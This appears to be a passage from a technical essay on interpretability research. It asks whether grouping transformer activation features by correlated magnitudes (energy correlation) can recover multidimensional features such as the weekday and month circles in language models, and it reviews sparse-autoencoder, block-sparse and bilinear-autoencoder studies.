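The minimum is at m = E{G″(s)}/E{G′(s)²}. For G(s) = s²/2, this gives one divided by the variance, which is correct for a Gaussian variable. In the full model, J is also quadratic in all the weights when the filters are fixed, so standard methods can find the best M. With 60 components, there are 1,830 weights. The researchers replaced the absolute value with log cosh to make the second derivatives well behaved.

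The algorithm starts from ICA and alternates between adjusting the filters slightly and solving for M again. Without further limits, some off-diagonal weights became so large that two filters turned into near copies of each other. Sasaki and colleagues prevented this by requiring each diagonal weight to be at least as large as the sum of the other weights in its row.

In tests with ten sources and 20,000 observations, the new method separated independent sources about as well as ICA and much better than correlated topographic analysis. When three of the ten sources depended on one another, it separated them better than either other method, and only its dependency matrix showed the group of three clearly. For the two sources with a correlation of 0.499, the new method gave 0.472 and ICA gave 0.01. The researchers also estimated a dependency matrix from the ICA components after fitting, but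 it did not reveal the group. The artificial data came from the new method's own model, which gave it an advantage.

For real data, Sasaki and colleagues chose inputs that had already gone through one stage of processing. They argue that energy correlations suit raw images and sounds because these are roughly symmetric, so positive and negative values of a linear feature are largely equivalent. This symmetry disappears at higher levels, so they do not expect energy correlations to be meaningful there. For example, the output of a complex cell is high when a pattern is present and near zero when it is absent, and no opposite pattern would make it equally negative.

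They first used 100,000 short excerpts from speech spectrograms, which show the strength of each frequency over time. Most off-diagonal weights in M were zero. The largest linked features with similar peak frequencies but more varied positions in time. In an earlier study with topographic ICA, neighbouring features had often differed in frequency. With simulated complex cells, the strongest links were often between long contours displaced slightly sideways from each other, which together would form a broader or slightly bent contour. Most pairs of components had only weak linear and energy correlations, but some had strong correlations of both kinds.

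A single weight mᵢⱼ represents both kinds of dependence, so these results don't show that energy correlation fails at higher levels. A pair with correlated energies but no sign correlation, like an edge filter and a bar filter at the same spot, doesn't fit the term |sᵢ − sⱼ|. Sasaki and colleagues describe an extension in which each pair also has a setting for positive, negative or no sign correlation. With no sign correlation, the term becomes √(sᵢ² + sⱼ²), as in topographic ICA. They left this for future work because the settings are discrete and score matching would no longer give a quadratic problem.

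## The argument for grouping transformer features by magnitude

A transformer's activation vectors are much further from raw data than image patches are, so Sasaki and colleagues' doubt about energy correlations at higher levels of processing applies to them too. The case for using energy correlations there anyway is an argument by analogy. An edge in a video activates several filters together, with signs that vary, and stays in view for several frames. If a feature of a text behaves similarly inside a transformer, magnitudes should show which directions belong to it. Success on video can't establish this, so each of the argument's four premises needs its own support:

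1. A multidimensional feature is present or absent as a whole.
2. While it is present, its signed coordinates do not predict one another.
3. Its presence persists over nearby tokens.
4. The method that decomposes the activation vectors yields signed coordinates whose squares measure how strongly the feature is present.

### Presence as a whole

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a d-dimensional feature as a function that assigns d numbers to some inputs and is undefined for the rest. The feature is active where it is defined; a weekday feature, for example, is active on tokens that name a day. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) similarly treats an activation vector as a sum of features, each confined to its own subspace and non-zero on only a small fraction of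 the data. In both models, the coordinates of a feature switch on together, like a group of filters modeled with a shared variance signal.

Suppose that the seven days lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, that all are equally common, and that a fraction p of tokens name one. On those tokens the two coordinates are s₁ = cos θ and s₂ = sin θ, where θ is the angle of the day. On all other tokens both are zero. The linear covariance is zero, because the average of cos θ sin θ over the seven days is zero. The average of cos² θ is 1/2 and the average of cos² θ sin² θ is 1/8, so

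cov(s₁², s₂²) = p/8 − (p/2)² = p(1 − 2p)/8.

This is the drifting grating again, before scaling to unit variance. Dividing by the variance of one energy, 3p/8 − p²/4, gives an energy correlation of

(1 − 2p)/(3 − 2p).

If one token in a thousand names a day (p = 0.001), the correlation is 0.333, and it approaches 1/3 as p shrinks. It falls to 0.17 at p = 0.3 and is negative above p = 0.5, because the two energies alternate while the feature is present, as they did for the grating.

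Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, but the largest source of variation in these representations was usually an "intensity" that changed the circle's radius. They suggest viewing the whole shape as a cone. A feature can therefore vary in strength, as a burst in video can.

The extra dimension helps with grouping. Suppose this dimension adds a third coordinate that equals 1 whenever the feature is present, which happens with probability p. Its energy covariance with either circle coordinate is p(1 − p)/2, which is positive for any p below 1, and for a rare feature the correlation is about 0.82. The third coordinate can then link the other two even if the feature is present most of the time.

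### What the coordinates predict

The premise that signed coordinates do not predict one another holds only for linear prediction. Rotating the axes slightly gives each day a different first coordinate. That coordinate then identifies the day and so determines the second coordinate, including its sign, even though the covariance between the two is still zero.

Theory gives some reason to expect such balanced arrangements. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry produces the circle in word embedding models. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other symmetries and use it to explain a spherical representation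 of celestial objects.

For weekdays or months, the theory gives coordinates that are sine and cosine waves around the circle. If all the days are equally common, waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, and so are a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. Storan and colleagues also mention saddle-shaped "Pringle" representations. Adding the coordinate cos 2θ to the circle gives the rim of a Pringle, which bends up and down twice on the way round. The energies of cos θ and cos 2θ have a covariance of p(1 − p)/4, and a correlation of about 2/3 if the feature is rare. Magnitudes link cos θ more strongly to cos 2θ than to sin θ.

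Circular features are also a partial answer to Sasaki and colleagues' objection that positive and negative values are no longer equivalent at higher levels. On the circle of months, reversing the signs of both coordinates turns January into July, which is also a valid value. The objection still holds for a feature such as "this text is in French", which has no such opposite.

The signs of a circle's coordinates can become predictable over several tokens. If a passage lists the days of the week in order, θ advances by 51.4° from one mention to the next. The average product of the first coordinate at one mention and the second coordinate at the next is ½ sin 51.4°, or about 0.39. As with the grating, the signs indicate whether θ is increasing or decreasing, but finding the plane does not require this information.

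### Irreducible features and shared topics

Two coordinates that switch on together need not describe one thing. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions. Either the parts are independent,

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

or the distribution is a mixture of two pieces that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions because b is always zero there. All these probabilities are conditional on the feature being active. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift meets either condition.

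Engels and colleagues give latitude and longitude as an example of independent parts. They doubt that the two belong to one feature, even though they often occur together. Their example of a mixture is "breed of dog" with a separate direction for each breed, since only one direction is active at a time.

In practice, two indices measure degrees of reducibility. The mixture index is the largest share of active tokens that fits in a narrow band around a straight line (or, in more dimensions, around a flat surface). For seven exact points on a circle, one for each day, the best narrow band runs through two points and contains 2/7 of the tokens, or 29 per cent. If each day has its own direction at right angles to the others, each coordinate is zero for six of the seven days, so the index is at least 86 per cent. The separability index is the smallest amount of information, over all rotations,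 that one part gives about the other. It is almost 2 bits for the seven points on the circle and zero for independent parts.

Energy correlation does not measure either property. Suppose that, in texts about food, a model represents how sweet a dish is and how hot it is on two signed scales. The two quantities are independent Gaussian variables where the topic is food, and both are zero elsewhere. If the topic is present at a fraction p of tokens, the energy correlation is

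(1 − p)/(3 − p).

At one token in a thousand this is 0.3331, compared with 0.3329 for the weekday circle. No realistic sample could separate these values, even though the weekday circle is a single irreducible feature and the other pair is two features with a common topic. Oyama and colleagues found such links among the components of word embeddings, where a tree built from the strongest energy correlations joined the components for spacecraft, aircraft and ships.

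The food example is also the simplest model of energy correlation from still images, which multiplies two Gaussian variables by one variance signal. If that signal only switches on and off, Engels and colleagues' definition counts the result as two features. If the signal also varies in strength while it is on, no rotation makes the two coordinates independent, and the same definition counts them as one feature. Whether a group found by magnitude counts as one feature can therefore depend on how the shared activity varies, as well as on what the coordinates represent.

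Looking only at tokens where the pair is active separates the two examples. On those tokens, the circle's two energies always add up to 1, so their correlation is −1, while the energies of sweetness and heat are uncorrelated. This check becomes less clear when the circle's radius varies, because changes in radius push both energies in the same direction. Still, it shows that energy correlation should come first, to find candidates, followed by a second test to examine their shape.

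### A separate latent for each day

The coordinates so far have been signed, but sparse autoencoders usually produce non-negative latents. Their training objective also favors sparse codes, which discourages the use of two shared coordinates. If only two latents span the plane of the circle, both must be active for nearly every day. With more latents, each day can have its own, so only one is active at a time.

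Engels and colleagues showed this with artificial data from a single circle. An autoencoder with two latents used both for every point. Two non-negative latents cannot cover the whole circle on their own, so the autoencoder also had to shift the circle with its constant vector. With ten latents, the directions spread out around the circle and only some latents were active for each point. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this arrangement tiling and found latents in Llama 3.1 8B that each responded most strongly to one day of the week.

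The sign of a non-negative latent carries no information, so there is no choice to make between grouping by correlated magnitudes and grouping by correlated signs. Subtracting the mean makes the latent negative wherever it was zero, but this negative sign only means that the latent is off.

The relationship between the latents also changes. Let each day have a latent that is 1 on tokens naming that day and 0 elsewhere. Two different days never share a token, so the average product of their energies is zero and the covariance is

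0 − (p/7)² = −p²/49.

The latents belong together, but their energies are negatively correlated because the latents tile the circle, not because they are non-negative. Four broad non-negative latents could also describe the circle, one for the positive part and one for the negative part of each coordinate. If the feature is active with probability p and its points are spread evenly around the circle, the energies of the positive parts of cos θ and sin θ have covariance p(1 − 2p)/32. This is positive for a rare feature because both parts are active together over a quarter of the circle.

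Bhalla and colleagues distinguish the same cases. If a small set of latents spans the whole structure, its members tend to be active together. If each latent covers a separate part, its members exclude one another. A third possibility, which they call dilution, has many redundant latents with partly overlapping ranges and a mixture of positive and negative relationships. They fit a model of which latents are on and off,

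p(s) ∝ exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ),

where sᵢ is now +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The number hᵢ accounts for how often the latent is active, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ for its direct relationship with latent j once the model has taken the others into account. They treat strong couplings of either sign as evidence for a group.

For rare latents, exclusion is hard to detect from pairs alone. If p is 0.001, two independent latents as rare as those for single days would share only about two tokens in every 100 million. Over the 500 million tokens on which Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoders, two such latents would share about ten tokens on average, while two weekday latents would share none. For latents ten times rarer, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and zero.

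### Pooling over nearby tokens

The order of the tokens provides stronger evidence. Suppose that 1 per cent of a text lies in passages such as timetables and diaries, where each token has a 10 per cent chance of naming a day, chosen at random each time. No other passage mentions a day. Overall, one token in a thousand then names a day and one in 7,000 names a particular day, such as Monday. At a single token, the energy covariance between Monday and Tuesday is

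0 − (1/7,000)² ≈ −2 × 10⁻⁸.

At two different tokens of the same passage, it is

0.01 × (0.1/7)² − (1/7,000)² ≈ +2 × 10⁻⁶.

The second covariance is about 100 times as large as the first and has the opposite sign. Summing each latent's energy over a window of tokens, as the bubbles model does over frames, therefore reverses the sign of the relationship, even when the window is only two tokens long. Within long passages, the correlation between the pooled energies of Monday and Tuesday is about 0.11 for a window of ten tokens and about 0.58 for a window of 100.

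In real text, how often two calendar words occur together depends on the interval between them, so the days mentioned are not random choices. This changes the strength of each link, but the sign is robust. If some pairs of mentions repeat the same day and the rest are spread evenly over the other days, the covariance across tokens stays positive as long as more than about 1 per cent of the pairs name two different days.

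Pooling matters much less for signed coordinates. For the same passages, the energy covariance of the circle's two coordinates is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at a single token and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ across two tokens of one passage, so the plane is easier to find without comparing different tokens. Temporal pooling is therefore most useful for the kind of code least like the one in the bubbles model.

The weekday example needs only a weak form of persistence, in which the feature returns within the same passage without staying active from token to token. Other features may stay active across neighbouring tokens, as an edge stays in view from frame to frame. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes that high-level features are similar at neighbouring tokens while low-level ones fluctuate, and trains only a chosen part of the code to be consistent over time. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) investigates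 whether each feature's own timescale can be learned from the data, since the latents of ordinary autoencoders already show temporal structure that their training does not use. If timescales differ this much, one window for all latents will be too short for some and too long for others.

A long window also links the weekday latents to anything else common in timetables and diaries, so a shared topic confounds the comparison across tokens as well. And some structure may not be detectable from nearby mentions. Karkada and colleagues found that the circle of months persisted in word embeddings of moderate dimension even when they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. A method that pooled energies within sentences would have lost its evidence for the group.

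### Decompositions with signed coordinates

The remaining premise concerns the decomposition method, which the researcher can choose. Some methods let latents take negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) proposes this for two-sided scales, such as male and female, and keeps the k latents with the largest absolute values. If latents cannot be negative, one coherent direction can split into two units that are never active together, according to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

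The evidence on performance is mixed. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the signed version reconstructed activations from a language model and a vision model less accurately than the usual non-negative one, contrary to earlier results. But it learned the most stable set of directions.

Signed latents do not by themselves provide coordinates whose squares measure presence. On the circle of months, a signed latent can represent January with a positive value and July with a negative one, so six latents cover all twelve months with one active latent per token. This code is as sparse as possible, and its latents exclude one another just as the seven weekday latents did. An objective that counts active latents one by one therefore still favors tiling.

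Squaring can also combine unrelated things. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses latents that, like energies, respond equally to opposite points. One of them was active for words such as "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other. A model that discards signs cannot tell these two groups apart. In natural images, a light bar and a dark bar at the same place also differ in sign, but they at least share an orientation.

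Block-sparse methods remove the incentive to tile by selecting groups of coordinates instead of single ones. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derive this from a model in which each block of coordinates is exactly zero with high probability and otherwise lies anywhere inside a ball of radius R with equal probability. If a block is present with probability q and the noise in each direction has variance σ², the most probable code minimises

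½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log((1 − q)V/q),

where z is the code, D contains the directions and V is the volume of the ball. For a block of two coordinates with q = 0.001, R = 1 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 0.08. Taken alone, the block is then worth switching on if its length √(z₁² + z₂²) exceeds 0.40, whatever its direction. A separate threshold of 0.40 on each coordinate would instead set z₂ to zero for every point of the weekday circle within 24° of the first axis.

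The block's length shows whether the feature is present, and the signed coordinates show where on the circle it lies. Because presence depends only on length, any rotation of the two axes is equally good. The same is true in independent subspace analysis, which Fel and colleagues name as a forerunner. They allow negative coordinates because requiring non-negative ones would restrict each block to a cone and exclude most of the circle.

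The connection is closest in the Group Lasso version. Its penalty is the sum of the lengths of all the blocks, and each length is the square root of a pooled energy. Apart from its scale, this penalty is the independent subspace objective with the square-root function and the opposite sign. The main differences are that the dictionary can have many more directions than the activation vector has entries, and that the method minimizes the penalty together with reconstruction error. The method is applied to one activation vector at a time, so it has no counterpart to the temporal part of a bubble.

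On artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, the three block-sparse versions recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance of each shape, close to the 99 per cent possible, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53 per cent. The methods were designed for data of this kind, but blocks also described the activations of the vision model DINOv3 more compactly than single directions did. The typical concept in DINOv3 had two to four dimensions.

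The researcher has to choose the size of the blocks, as with the pools of four filters in images. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which also selects blocks by their magnitude, proves that one block can contain a whole feature if it has at least as many dimensions as the feature. Smaller blocks split the feature, while a larger block has room for two features with a common topic.

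### When signs are informative

Whitening followed by an orthogonal decomposition removes all linear correlations, so only magnitudes can then reveal a group. But transformer researchers often project raw activation vectors onto directions they choose, and the signs of these projections can be correlated.

Take the directions of the seven days themselves and assume that no other feature contributes to them. If δ is the angle between two of these directions, the signed projections have a correlation of cos δ. For a rare feature, the correlation of their energies is close to (2 + cos 2δ)/3:

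| Directions | Angle | Correlation of signed projections | Correlation of energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day apart | 51° | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Two days apart | 103° | −0.22 | 0.37 |
| Three days apart | 154° | −0.90 | 0.87 |
| At right angles | 90° | 0 | 0.33 |

The energy correlation between any two directions in the plane is at least 1/3, so it links them all. The signed correlation is zero for directions at right angles, but it gives the order of the days around the circle. The energy correlation gets this order wrong because it is higher for days three apart than for neighbouring days. So for signed projections on raw activations, magnitudes are better for deciding which directions form a group, and signs are better for ordering the directions within it.

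Signs can also help to find the group if the coordinates have non-zero means while the feature is present. Suppose that two coordinates are independent Gaussian variables with mean 1 and variance 1 when the feature is present, and are both zero otherwise. If the feature is rare, their linear correlation is about 0.5 and their energy correlation is about 0.4. Both coordinates tend to be positive at the same tokens, so linear correlation detects the shared presence at least as well as energy correlation does. After whitening, the linear correlation is zero, but the energy correlation is still about 0.4.

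Nonzero means are likely when a feature has an intensity, as the weekday cone does, or when some of its values are much more common than others. The cone's intensity coordinate is always positive while the feature is present, so projections onto any two directions with a positive component along the intensity axis will have positively correlated signs, even if the directions' positions on the circle are unrelated.

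## Measurements on language models

The weekday circle came from a search that grouped latents by direction, without measuring how often they were active together. Engels and colleagues took sparse autoencoders for two language models and calculated the cosine similarity of the latents, the cosine of the angle between their directions. For layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, a standard method for grouping similar items. Spectral clustering was difficult with the 65,536 latents of a Mistral 7B autoencoder, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster. At layer 8, this gave about 2,700 clusters.

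The method can find the weekdays because their latents are spread around the whole circle. If they are evenly spaced, neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, so links between neighbours connect all seven, even though some days point in nearly opposite directions. Unlike energy correlation, the method would not link two perpendicular axes of the same plane.

Engels and colleagues expected a large improvement from combining cosine similarity with Jaccard similarity, but left this for future work. The Jaccard similarity of two latents is the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is active.

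### Scoring irreducibility

For each GPT-2 cluster, Engels and colleagues rebuilt the activation vectors from the cluster's latents alone, leaving out tokens where none of those latents was active. They then projected these vectors onto the planes spanned by principal components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, and calculated the separability and mixture indices in each plane. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest an irreducible feature.

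They estimated the separability index from 1,000 rotations of the points, sorting the points into a 40 × 40 grid for each rotation. For the mixture index, they used gradient descent to find the best band. The band extended on either side of its centre line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line.

They averaged both indices over the planes and ranked the 1,000 clusters by separability × (1 − mixture index). The weekdays ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. When they combined the indices another way, the weekdays and years ranked 8th and 12th, but the months fell to 105th.

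The researchers had already found these circles by looking at plots of about 500 clusters, so the ranking only confirmed that the scores were useful. In Mistral they inspected about 2,000 clusters, recovered the weekdays and months, and found no other feature that was clearly irreducible. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their clustering had missed them.

The researchers assumed that a feature is present or absent as a whole when they dropped the tokens where every latent in a cluster was off, so this search does not test that assumption. They also did not use the order of the tokens, so the search does not test persistence either.

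### Moving a point around the circle

The interventions give better evidence that the models use the weekday plane. Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 weekday and 143 month questions. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions, so a model can have both circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

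To change the day represented in the model, the researchers fitted a circle to the first five principal components of the activations at the day's token. They moved the point to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried many angles and radii at layer 5 of Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

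The plane from the clustered latents worked nearly as well. The researchers measured success by subtracting the new answer's logit (the model's score for a token) from the original answer's, so lower values are better. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.01 with this plane and −2.58 with a circle fitted directly to that layer. When they applied both to layer 6 without refitting, the plane still gave −2.32, while the circle gave 0.03.

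The signed coordinates therefore identify which day is present, as in a block-sparse code, while the pooled energy can show at most that some day is present.

### The radius and the surrounding text

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined what the radius represents, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that divided confidence between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the wording became more even, the activations moved inwards along the line between one of the days and the ring's centre, not around the ring towards the other day. At an even split, the average radius was 21 to 27 per cent smaller than in prompts that committed to one day, while the angle to the nearest day hardly changed.

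This supports the premise that magnitudes measure how strongly a feature is present. But Gupta and colleagues measured the radius from the centre of the ring, while the energy of a raw projection measures distance from zero, which may not be the ring's centre.

This difference matters because the surrounding text also shifts the activations. The researchers took almost 50,000 excerpts of 16 tokens from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, and used a third of them to find the weekday plane. In the rest, activations for the same day had a root-mean-square scatter of 0.65 ring radii, compared with 0.90 between the centres of neighbouring days. They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, so most of it had come from the context, which shifted all seven days together.

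Such shifts add energy unrelated to weekdays. Their typical size, calculated from the two figures for scatter, is about √(0.65² − 0.23²) = 0.61 ring radii. If a Gaussian shift of this size occurs at every token, independently in the two coordinates, and one token in a thousand names a day, the energy correlation of the two coordinates falls from 0.33 to about 0.002. A few million tokens would be enough to detect this correlation, but slight dependences in the background could easily hide it. A method should therefore separate the feature from its context, for instance with an autoencoder, before squaring anything.

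In the same study, Gupta and colleagues dispute that the circle represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" moves Monday's representation towards Tuesday's. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of similar size. Moving a day's activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large movement outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

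They also moved an activation around the ring at constant speed in layer 2. The model's later activations and output changed little near each day and rapidly in between, so they conclude that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. But other concepts may lie between the days. In the Mistral clusters, Engels and colleagues found "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The web excerpts all ended in the name of a day, so they could not have shown this.

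The earlier calculation of energy correlation already assumed seven points, so separate states do not affect it. The points are also nearly evenly spaced, which fits the premise that the coordinates do not predict each other linearly, at least if the days are about equally common. But separate states weaken the case for a plane over seven latents, because seven latents are enough to identify the day.

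### Co-activity in blocks of text

Latents can also be grouped by when they are active. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. It ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two latents as co-occurring if both exceeded 1 somewhere in the same block. Latents for different weekdays can therefore co-occur even though they are never active on the same token.

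The researchers computed five similarity measures from the counts and clustered the latents with each. One measure, the phi coefficient, is the ordinary correlation between two variables that are either 0 or 1. Because 0 and 1 equal their own squares, it is also the correlation between their energies. It therefore closely resembles the energy correlation of pooled activity in the bubbles model, except that it depends only on whether each latent was active in a block.

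Li and colleagues tested each measure by comparing its clusters with the latents' directions. They calculated how well the clusters agreed with a second set based on cosine similarity, and how accurately a simple classifier could predict a latent's cluster from its direction. The phi coefficient did best on both tests. Its agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels, and its classifier accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

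One possible reason is that the phi coefficient is zero for independent latents, no matter how common they are. The overlap coefficient divides the number of blocks that contain both latents by the number that contain the rarer one, so it is 0.5 when one latent occurs in 1 per cent of blocks and an independent one occurs in half of them. The simple matching coefficient is the share of blocks in which two latents are both present or both absent, so it is 0.98 for two independent latents that each occur in 1 per cent of blocks.

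With so many latents, even a weak relationship can be hundreds of standard deviations from chance, so these figures show that the relationship exists but not that it is strong. The groups were also very broad. When the researchers set the number of groups to three, one was active mainly on code and mathematics, another on dialogue and short messages, and the third on scientific papers. This supports persistence at the level of topics. Autoencoders trained with temporal priors provide some evidence that narrower features persist too.

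Li and colleagues used direction as the standard, so their tests could not show whether grouping latents by co-activity finds groups that grouping by direction misses. The tests also don't show whether the latents in a group form one multidimensional feature, since latents that share a topic also co-occur.

### Subspaces without latents

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, work directly with activation vectors. They rotate the whole space, divide the new coordinates into subspaces, and adjust the rotation to bring each point as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within each subspace. If two subspaces share a lot of information during training, the method merges them.

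Suppose that one variable has three possible values, each with its own direction in a plane, and another variable lies along a third axis. The points lie along three lines when projected onto that plane, so they have close neighbours. Projecting them onto a plane that mixes the two variables spreads them out. Huang and Hahn expect the possible values within a subspace to exclude one another, as the days of the week do.

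The method is related to independent subspace analysis. Rotating a vector does not change its entropy (a measure of how spread out its distribution is), so reducing the entropy of its separate parts reduces the dependence between them. Independent subspace analysis does this with a fixed density that depends only on the length of each part. Huang and Hahn instead use neighbour distances as a rough substitute for entropy, and these distances also depend on signs. Reversing the signs of randomly chosen activation vectors would leave every energy the same but change many vectors' neighbours, so the method's success does not show that magnitudes alone would be enough.

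To evaluate the subspaces in GPT-2 small, they used five pieces of information that earlier research had traced through the model, such as the previous token or the subject of a sentence. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another input and measured the effect on the output. They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if only one of many has any:

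| Source of the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distances | 0.71 |
| Clusters of autoencoder latents | 0.56 |
| Principal components, two orderings | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider values above 0.6 satisfactory. The new method did not consistently outperform clustered latents. For the name of the subject, the latents scored 0.74 and the new method 0.50, before adjustment for the size or variance of the subspaces. The researchers also chose the best settings for their own method from the results of these tests, which favours it in the comparison.

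Some of the subspaces conflict with the premise that features are usually absent. At layer 4, separate subspaces contained the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. Every token has an identity and a position, so these variables are always present. If the pooled energy of a k-dimensional subspace is constant and the energies of its coordinates have equal variances, the average correlation between two of those energies is −1/(k − 1), which is −1 for a plane and about −0.02 for 64 dimensions. Energy correlation can link such coordinates only if the strength of the representation varies.

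Huang and Hahn also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B with false statements, such as the claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When a statement was repeated, the model could complete it with the answer in the text or the one it had learned in training. In Qwen, changing one 256-dimensional subspace affected the model's use of learned knowledge but not its use of the text, while changing a 64-dimensional subspace mainly affected its use of the text. Because the merging began with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, the method could not isolate anything as small as the weekday plane.

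### Squared latents

Among these methods, the bilinear autoencoder is the closest to an energy detector. After *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* had introduced a version for finding multidimensional features, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, developed latents of the form

z = Σⱼ λⱼ (vⱼᵀx)²

where x is the activation vector, the vⱼ are directions and the λⱼ are learned weights. If the directions are perpendicular and of unit length and all the weights are 1, z is the pooled energy of a subspace. With a negative weight, a latent can also respond to activity along one direction in the absence of activity along another.

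The penalty that makes these latents sparse rewards energy correlation. For the values of one latent at n tokens, it is

(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1)

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖z‖₂ the square root of the sum of squares. It is 0 if the latent is active at a single token and 1 if it is equally active at all of them. (The latent also learns an offset, taken here as zero.) If z is a pooled energy b, then ‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ = √n E{b}/√E{b²}, so reducing the penalty means increasing the average of b² relative to the squared average of b. At fixed variances, this favours sparse coordinates with correlated energies, as the quadratic version of the bubbles objective does. The penalty has no temporal part, since shuffling the tokens would not change it.

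The autoencoder also has to reconstruct the table of products xxᵀ instead of x itself. The products of different entries preserve their relative signs, as the third filter did for the drifting grating, so the table loses only the overall sign of x.

Dooms and colleagues report that latents combining several directions reduced reconstruction error in language models, and that multidimensional structure was very common. They also report that autoencoders with different geometric assumptions recovered the same input subspace, although their individual latents differed. One would expect this if the data determine subspaces but not the axes within them, as in independent subspace analysis. But a stable overall subspace does not guarantee that each latent's small subspace is stable.

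They prove that squared latents are far more selective than linear ones in high dimensions. For a random unit vector with 1,024 entries and a threshold of ½, a squared latent is about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as likely to be active as a linear one. However, the same threshold is stricter for the squared latent, because a squared projection exceeds ½ only if the projection itself exceeds 0.71 in size. With the same cut-off for the projection, the squared latent would be active twice as often, because it is active for projections of either sign.

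These results support using squares to measure presence, with a complication similar to the one for the weekday ring. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, the first digits of years formed a circle not centred at zero. The distance from zero therefore varies around the circle, so a pooled energy depends on the digits as well as on whether a year is present.

### Signed latents

*AbsTopK* compares its signed latents with two kinds of non-negative latents, TopK and JumpReLU, on four language models. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest values, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The signed latents did better overall, both on seven tasks that involved detecting concepts or steering the model and on three measures that needed no labels.

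In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, signed latents reconstructed real activations less accurately than non-negative ones, contrary to *AbsTopK*. The paper suggests that differences in training may explain the disagreement. On artificial data, allowing negative values reduced the error by 30 to 40 per cent.

Neither result concerns groups of latents. With an autoencoder that has signed latents, one could calculate the linear and energy correlations for the same pairs and test which better recovers known groups. None of these studies makes that comparison. Li and colleagues compared measures of co-activity for non-negative latents, whose values equal their magnitudes. Fel and colleagues used signed coordinates for their block-sparse results, but with artificial data and a vision model. The weekday and month planes would be suitable test cases, because interventions have already shown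 that language models use them.
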